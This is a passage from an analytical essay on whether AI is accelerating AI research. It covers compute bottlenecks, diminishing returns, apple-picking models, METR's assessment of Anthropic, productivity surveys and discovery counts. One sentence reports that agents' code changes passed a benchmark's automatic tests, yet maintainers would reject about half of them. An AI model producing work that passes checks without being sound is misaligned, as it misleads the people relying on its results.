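Whitfill and Wu leave the question open. The first version has better data, but if it were right, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the answer. Both versions rest on just 27 observations and a lot of guesswork. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year took nine times as much compute as its final training runs. An error in the ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant. But a constant ratio also implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so there is very little evidence for estimating the second version.

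Even a correct estimate for those years might not apply to research done by AI, because staff and compute grew together and nobody has seen what happens when labour grows a hundredfold on a fixed stock of chips. Better researchers can choose more promising experiments, design them more carefully, and learn more from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. AI researchers that kept getting better at this could keep raising the limit set by the chips, though a one-off improvement wouldn't remove it.

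### Methods that need larger training runs

Chips could also limit how much good a discovery does. Most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced were larger in larger training runs, so some of them might have been worth little if compute had stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model, in which T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) · T

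The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, which makes capability 1,000. Better methods that raise A to 100 raise capability to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000 or a million, adds nothing because the training run is too small to benefit. But if the company then increases its compute tenfold, the unused methods start to work and capability rises a hundredfold, to a million.

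In this model, a fixed stock of chips limits the capability AI researchers can reach, however clever they are. Adding chips raises that limit immediately. If methods are already ahead of compute, and compute grows by 25 per cent a year, capability grows by 56 per cent a year.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation for the same evidence. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of the same compute, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

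The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to the level of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, gives this reply some support. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, a 32-fold speedup on a problem of fixed size. Some of the gain came from techniques already in use elsewhere, so the pace overstates what new research can achieve at a fixed scale. Still, the speedup is far larger than one would expect if better methods depended entirely on larger runs.

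### The tenth that AI can't do

Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the work of research and people have to do the rest. If AI does its share s times as fast as people did, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

If AI does nine tenths of the work 10 times as fast, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. At 100 times as fast, the figure is 9.2. Even if AI finishes its share instantly, research goes only 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to the parts of an algorithm.

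*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an online essay from the time of GPT-4, makes a similar calculation for staff. If AI takes over half the tasks, the people it frees can work on the other half, which is like doubling the number of researchers. Taking over 90 per cent is like having ten times as many. By the same arithmetic, going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the maximum speed-up from ten times to a hundred, so most of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks. A company could automate half its research, see progress at most double, and then speed up far more as it automated the rest.

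Companies can sometimes work around the tenth of the work that AI can't do, contrary to what the argument assumes. If AI is bad at judging which of ten ideas is best, a company might test all ten, although that would use more compute. A tenfold limit is also not very restrictive, since it allows ten years' worth of today's research in a single year.

Uneven abilities could also make progress come in bursts, which Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes, one using 90 units of compute and the other 10. AI cuts the larger one's compute use tenfold every year, and nobody improves the smaller one. The total falls from 100 units to 19 in the first year, to 10.9 in the second and to 10.1 in the third, so efficiency rises 5.3-fold, then 1.7-fold, then by 8 per cent. If AI progress passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration during the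 first year, it would fall back below that threshold once the smaller process used most of the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research where testing a change takes little compute, such as making finished models run more efficiently. They expect it to help less with designing new architectures, because a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a design is better.

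Even if Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, ordinary progress can survive one. By the third year of the example, the neglected process uses 99 per cent of the compute, and any improvement to it is worth about ten times as much as at the start. The company would move its researchers to that process, and progress would continue at whatever pace they could manage.

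### Picking the low apples

Agents may also stop making progress on tasks that they do well. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. In Jones's equation, a unit of research effort has the same effect whether people or machines supply it. In the apple-picking model, both can find the easy improvements, but only people can find the hard ones.

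Let h be the share of the apples within the robot's reach, x and y the money spent on people and robots, and p and q the rates at which they find apples. Then:

share of apples left = h · e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) · e^(−px)

Suppose the first $10,000 spent on people picks 1 per cent of the apples. Robots can reach only 30 per cent of the tree, but they search that part ten times as fast per dollar. The first $135,000 spent on robots then picks 22 per cent of all the apples, which would take about $250,000 with people. The next $135,000 spent on robots picks less than 6 per cent, while people would now pick almost 10 per cent for the same money. A sensible owner would therefore start with robots and then switch to people. Robots alone could never pick more than 30 per cent, however much the owner spent.

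In most models of AI research, better AI makes progress permanently faster. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each new generation of agents brings a single jump, after which progress returns to the human pace until a more capable generation arrives. They think progress would look fairly smooth in practice, partly because companies release new AI models so often.

Cunningham and Shetty collected examples from early 2026 that fit this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together improved the result by around 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but he didn't consider them ground-breaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements by AI systems saved about 1 per cent each, while Muon, a training method that people developed for the contest,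 saved 21 per cent and has since spread to much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty give only very loose estimates of how much human work an agent's finds were worth, putting it at about a week in one place and about a month in another.

METR (2026) tested the idea more directly by measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people achieve equal improvements. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR interviewed two leading NanoGPT contestants and estimated from the interviews that each 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour. It then gave agents the record-holding program from March 2026 and let them spend heavily on improving it.

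None of the results from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The longest horizon was about $3,000, which corresponds to a speed-up of a little over 1 per cent. By comparison, people had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

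METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, but doubts that spending more carefully would have got them much further. The test also covered only agents working alone, and people who use agents might do better than people or agents on their own. Its main weakness now is its age, because it left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, as The Decoder points out, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

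How fast the robots grow therefore matters more than their height in any one month. Cunningham and Shetty extend the model by letting the robot eat the apples it picks and grow taller. Suppose it has just gained 10 centimetres of reach, which brings 50 more apples within range. If four apples add a centimetre to its height, it grows by another 12.5 centimetres, and the gains keep increasing as long as the apples stay equally dense. If a centimetre takes six apples, it grows by only 8.3, and the gains die away. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach, which nobody has counted. People keep picking in the meantime, and the model leaves out the new apples that their discoveries can bring within the robot's reach.

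### Chess and the case against an explosion

A more general worry is that intelligence yields diminishing returns. The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to make this case on the blog of Princeton's CITP. A player whose Elo rating is 100 points higher than an opponent's should win 64 per cent of the time. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, yet the ratings of the best programs rose only linearly. If designing AI is like playing chess, Felten argues, a machine that is many times more intelligent will be only slightly better at designing its successor, and Good's intelligence explosion won't happen.

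The analogy depends heavily on the choice of scale. Each 100 points on the Elo scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a player 1,000 points ahead is the favourite by roughly 300 to 1. The straight line in ratings is therefore an exponential curve in odds. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rises in a straight line when compute grows exponentially, but we can't tell from that line how much each point adds to research effort. Chess is also an awkward example for anyone who doubts that progress will continue, because steady gains of this kind took programs past the best human players in the 1990s.

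Thorstad extends Felten's point to other fields. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

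Thorstad's broader argument is that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Chalmers offers the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better than the average person at designing machines and designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but still unable to design a computer.

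Thorstad argues that research gets harder over time, for AI as well as for people, mostly because the easier problems have already been solved. He accepts that AI would avoid some of the difficulty, because it can absorb a growing body of knowledge more easily than a student can.

AI may become transformative without an intelligence explosion, though, and Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He also made his arguments before most of the evidence about AI systems doing research was available, so newer measurements could provide the evidence he asks for.

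### Patel and Erdil

Two forecasts from November 2026 show how much the date of transformative AI depends on these limits. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites signs that AI is already speeding up research, as well as AI's recent progress in fields where answers are easy to verify.

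Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study that found an r of 0.83 for chess software, expects a longer wait. Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to the summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040.

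Patel's forecast depends on two things, and each faces different limits. First, AI has to be able to do the hardest research, including work such as choosing a research direction, which is hard to check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says today's models still lack basic learning abilities and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His forecast therefore requires AI research to be easier to automate than most office jobs. Quick, automatic feedback is one reason it might be. But METR's agents stalled on NanoGPT, where a training run takes less than two minutes, so quick feedback wasn't enough for the models METR tested.

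Second, AI researchers have to make much faster progress without waiting for many more chips. A large supply of excellent AI researchers could do that if σ is 2.58, but if σ is near zero, they would add little until companies had built more data centres. Methods that help only in larger runs would cause the same delay. Erdil's dates are consistent with several of these limits holding for years while companies overcome them one by one.

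Erdil's estimate of a 20 per cent chance within about two years is high, so he doesn't treat any of the limits as certain. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent, and they agreed that the gap isn't huge. Their expectations for 2027 differ much more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

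## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. But Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, and up to August the public record of new algorithms showed no clear acceleration.

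### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more internal data than outsiders usually see. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also interviewed about 15 employees. The scores included those of unreleased models, which METR dated by when most employees could start using them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Those dates matter because a model can help with research before the public knows it exists.

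The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. To calculate the scores, METR had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the main analysis understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

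Overall, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and progressed about twice as fast with it. The 80 per cent is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement,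 and that with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI was still mostly assisting people. METR understood that it couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

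Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers speed up. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

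METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's earlier statements understated how fast it was moving, even though a company about to sell shares to the public might want to look fast. In August its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from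 its July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### One jump or a faster trend?

A single unusually good model can make a trend look steeper than it is. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored far above its predecessors. If Mythos was a one-time jump and progress then continued at its old pace, a line fitted through the models before and after it would still be steeper than the old trend.

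*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone fit that account, but the unreleased ones don't, because their scores kept climbing faster than the old trend after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph to allow for both a jump and a change of slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to affect researchers' results. dprkay suspects that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

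| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump plus faster trend | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

Epoch AI's public index shows a similar result. Anthropic's best score on it rose about 1.7 times as fast between September 2025 and June 2026 as it had before. Two versions of one index aren't independent evidence, but this one uses only public models. All of these estimates together are hard to explain without some real acceleration.

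The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. The 2024 speed-up, which Epoch AI estimates at 90 per cent, coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, at a time when AI still did very little AI research. Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later, which may explain part of its own acceleration in late 2025. That would fit METR's view that AI wasn't the main cause at first.

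Combined figures for several companies can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. The total therefore grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company sped up.

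### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would have to work about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps:

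1. Efficiency has to make up for compute. METR found that training compute was growing no faster than before, so better methods have to provide all the extra progress. If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, efficiency now has to grow three times as fast to double the total. If efficiency contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

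2. Researchers have to make up for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and that the second hasn't grown faster than usual. Multiplying the speed of researchers by 4 then only doubles research effort, and multiplying it by 9 triples it. Researchers therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

3. Discoveries get harder sooner. When efficiency grows faster, researchers use up the easy improvements faster too. The staff is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 to allow for several months of this.

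Tenfold here means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking. This helps much more than making the team ten times as large, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

The next table shows what the first two steps imply if efficiency used to provide half of all progress:

| Researchers work | Efficiency grows | Overall progress is |
|---|---|---|
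| 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 12 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

The third step could easily add more than Cotra allows for. Suppose research effort used to triple every year and progress is proportional to effort (λ = 1). If efficiency has grown at twice its old rate for five months, the required speedup of researchers rises from 4x to 10x. If it has grown at 2.5 times the old rate, the required speedup rises from about 6x to about 25x. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain in both directions.

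The second step is the most doubtful. If labour had only a third of the weight in research, researchers would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast even if discoveries didn't get harder. The answer also depends on σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. Cotra implicitly sets it at 1. If σ is 0.8, the required speedup is about 5 to 14 times. If it is 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could only double research effort, so efficiency couldn't grow 2.5 or 3 times as fast. So if METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, a shortage of chips for experiments hasn't limited AI researchers as severely as the most pessimistic estimates of σ imply.

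Anyone who doubts that researchers have become ten times as fast has reason to think that overall progress sped up less than METR estimates, or that AI caused less of the speedup. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in the analysis with all developers, researchers would need to work about 3 times as fast instead of 9. Hiring and better purchased data would reduce the speedup needed further.

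A tenfold speed-up of researchers wouldn't bring the feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration to a strength of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Their figure of 0.56 assumes that AI multiplied all research effort by four. With Cotra's equal weights, tenfold faster researchers raise effort only 3.2-fold, which gives a strength of 0.47 over the same 16 index points. Anthropic's staff were also using better models by October than the one in that calculation, so the gain is spread over more points, which lowers the strength further. But these figures assume a return to research of 1. At a return of 2.1, the strength over 16 points would be 0.98, just below the threshold.

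Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Compounding requires a feedback loop strong enough to keep raising the pace, and METR's estimate of the current pace doesn't show that such a loop exists.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a different threshold, which is met when capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. The company wrote in the document it filed before selling shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that the company has already met it.

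### Why researchers' own estimates mislead

Anthropic's staff give a figure close to Cotra's. In October, they voted with emoji in informal polls on the company's messaging system, and estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced developers of open-source software. Their tasks took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet they believed the tools were making them faster. The trial tested the AI of early 2025, so it doesn't show how useful today's models are.

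METR started a larger trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Participants often ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and probably underestimated the speed-up.

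Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey published in May, technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 times. Part of the difference is that people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, which add less value than the time they would take without AI suggests. The same workers estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when a different group in the trial was working more slowly with AI. In the table above, researchers who work 1.4 to 2 times as fast make overall progress only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

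Small changes in a survey can also distort the result. METR (2026) criticised the small sample, framing and coarse answer options of a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey was meant to show that AI could not yet automate research, so in this case METR was warning against relying on low figures.

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for Mythos Preview is ambiguous. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research offers a precise interpretation, which is that having AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast without it, even in meetings. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

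Counts of output seem more objective, but they can overstate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies researchers' total output at least doubled. For example, if coding has a weight of one-third in research, eight times as much code doubles output. The argument assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, and other METR staff disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

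AI-written code can also look more finished than it is. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. This is another reason to expect AI to speed up ordinary work less than benchmark scores imply.

### Automating tasks without faster progress

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, distinguishes between automating research tasks and speeding up research progress. AI could take over most of a lab's tasks without speeding up progress if the remaining tasks are the bottleneck, or if the extra work only offsets diminishing returns.

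OpenAI's latest figures are mainly about tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to customers to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

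An agent's success rate can double without research going twice as fast. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the average task takes 2.8 hours, only slightly less than without the agent. At 46 per cent it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast as without the agent. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate can rise because agents improve or because researchers learn which tasks to give them.

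OpenAI's models have nevertheless improved faster on Epoch AI's index, by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with the earlier trend of 14 for the leading models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a larger training run could explain the difference as well as AI-assisted research could. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that when OpenAI first described this acceleration in detail in September, its chief scientist was worried enough to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

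Google DeepMind is the best example of Narayanan's distinction. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that by October 2026 AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

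A month later, in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. He called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, since AI may supply much of the extra research effort the company needs just to keep up its old pace. The situation may also have changed in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

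Companies could publish better evidence than task counts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much AI research is automated or what effects the automation has. Among other measures, they propose tracking capital's share of research spending, which would show how far companies are paying for machines instead of people. Combined with a capability index, this could help distinguish automation that speeds up progress from automation that doesn't.

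### Have discoveries become more frequent?

If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries should be coming faster in fields where anyone can count them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and the researchers audited it as best they could. They looked for any change of pace around January 2026, including discoveries whether or not the discoverers credited AI.

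Security showed the sharpest acceleration. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. METR confirmed that AI had found 18 of the 39. The count for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and Microsoft's count was on course to reach about 2.5 times its 2025 level.

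These counts may exaggerate the benefit, because more serious kinds of vulnerability generally increased less. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent on the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent. That gap may narrow, since attacks often come months or years after a flaw is disclosed.

METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server almost doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found three that AI had helped to solve that year, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude helped to disprove. METR called this weak evidence because few problems on the lists are solved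 in any year.

It has since become much stronger. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed the proof the next day. The problem is on three of METR's five lists.

Algorithms are the closest of the three fields to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven records it examined. The chess program Stockfish gained about 50 Elo points a year between 2013 and 2026, with no recent change of pace, and a language model was credited in only one of its updates. AI made five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record time by about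 23 per cent, an improvement that was not unusually large for that contest.

METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI system had set new records on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible reason for the difference is that companies have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities with AI. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for that work. AI may also be better suited to some kinds of problem than others. People have also spent years improving NanoGPT and Stockfish, so the remaining improvements may be too hard for an agent to find.

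Secrecy could also hide an acceleration, since companies have little reason to publish methods that make their training cheaper. The gains they do publish are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one frequently used calculation 23 per cent faster, but this cut the training time of its Gemini models by only 1 per cent. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient.

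Outsiders may also get weaker help from AI than insiders do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited how much the model would help with building leading AI models. Public contests could therefore show little acceleration even if the company's own researchers were getting a lot of help.

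## Would continued progress be enough to transform the economy?

AI that could do nearly all the work people do would almost certainly transform the economy, but AI could improve for many years without getting that far. In November 2026, a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, while economists still struggled to find any clear effect of AI on US productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts and found that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast it is coming.

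### How far could software improve?

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought point out that software efficiency has a limit, because a program with only a basic calculator's computing power will never match a top expert. They estimate how far away that limit is in two steps, starting from a future AI system that can do all AI research.

The first step compares that system with a person. Davidson and Houlden's 10,000-fold gap between its training and a human lifetime of learning is rough, so they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold. The second step lists ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person does:

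| Possible advantage over human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data than one lifetime supplies | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better explanations and examples | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| More of the changes that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
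| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. Including the first step brings their total to between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶, or 6 to 16 years of progress if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year.

The first row has the widest range and a weak basis. It applies the Chinchilla rule for language models, about 20 tokens of text for each adjustable number in the model, to the brain. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections and takes in about 10⁹ tokens in 30 years, if each second counts as one token. By that rule, it gets about two million times too little data. But a second of sight and sound contains far more information than a token of text, so the shortfall may be much smaller.

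Since the estimate starts from AI that can already do all AI research, it can't show that software will get that far. The human brain is better evidence on that point. If a person learns with about 10²⁴ operations, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many. If AI then stalled below human ability, the cause would have to be something other than a shortage of computation. Machines that matched people at every job, and that companies could copy cheaply, would hardly need to surpass people to transform the economy.

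### Does intelligence have diminishing returns?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, suspects that extra intelligence soon stops helping. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in an essay republished by Asia Times, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He grants that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can get much of the same benefit from external tools.

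AI's results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and the Lean and Mathlib communities then verified the proof by computer. Earlier in the year, AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. People with computers were evidently not close to the limit in mathematics. Chollet could reply that speed and memory produced these results, but that hardly matters to the inevitability premise, since an economy gains as much from fast reasoning as from deep reasoning.

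A weaker version of the argument still holds, because mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI. A proof needs no new measurements, and a computer can check it. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that in many fields trained people are already close to the "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody could predict. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting elections, for example.

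Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, given everything anyone could know. One common score for a forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. Over many such elections, a forecaster who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. One who says 70 per cent will average 0.21, and no forecaster can do better than that, however intelligent.

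Chaotic systems have a similar limit, because small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

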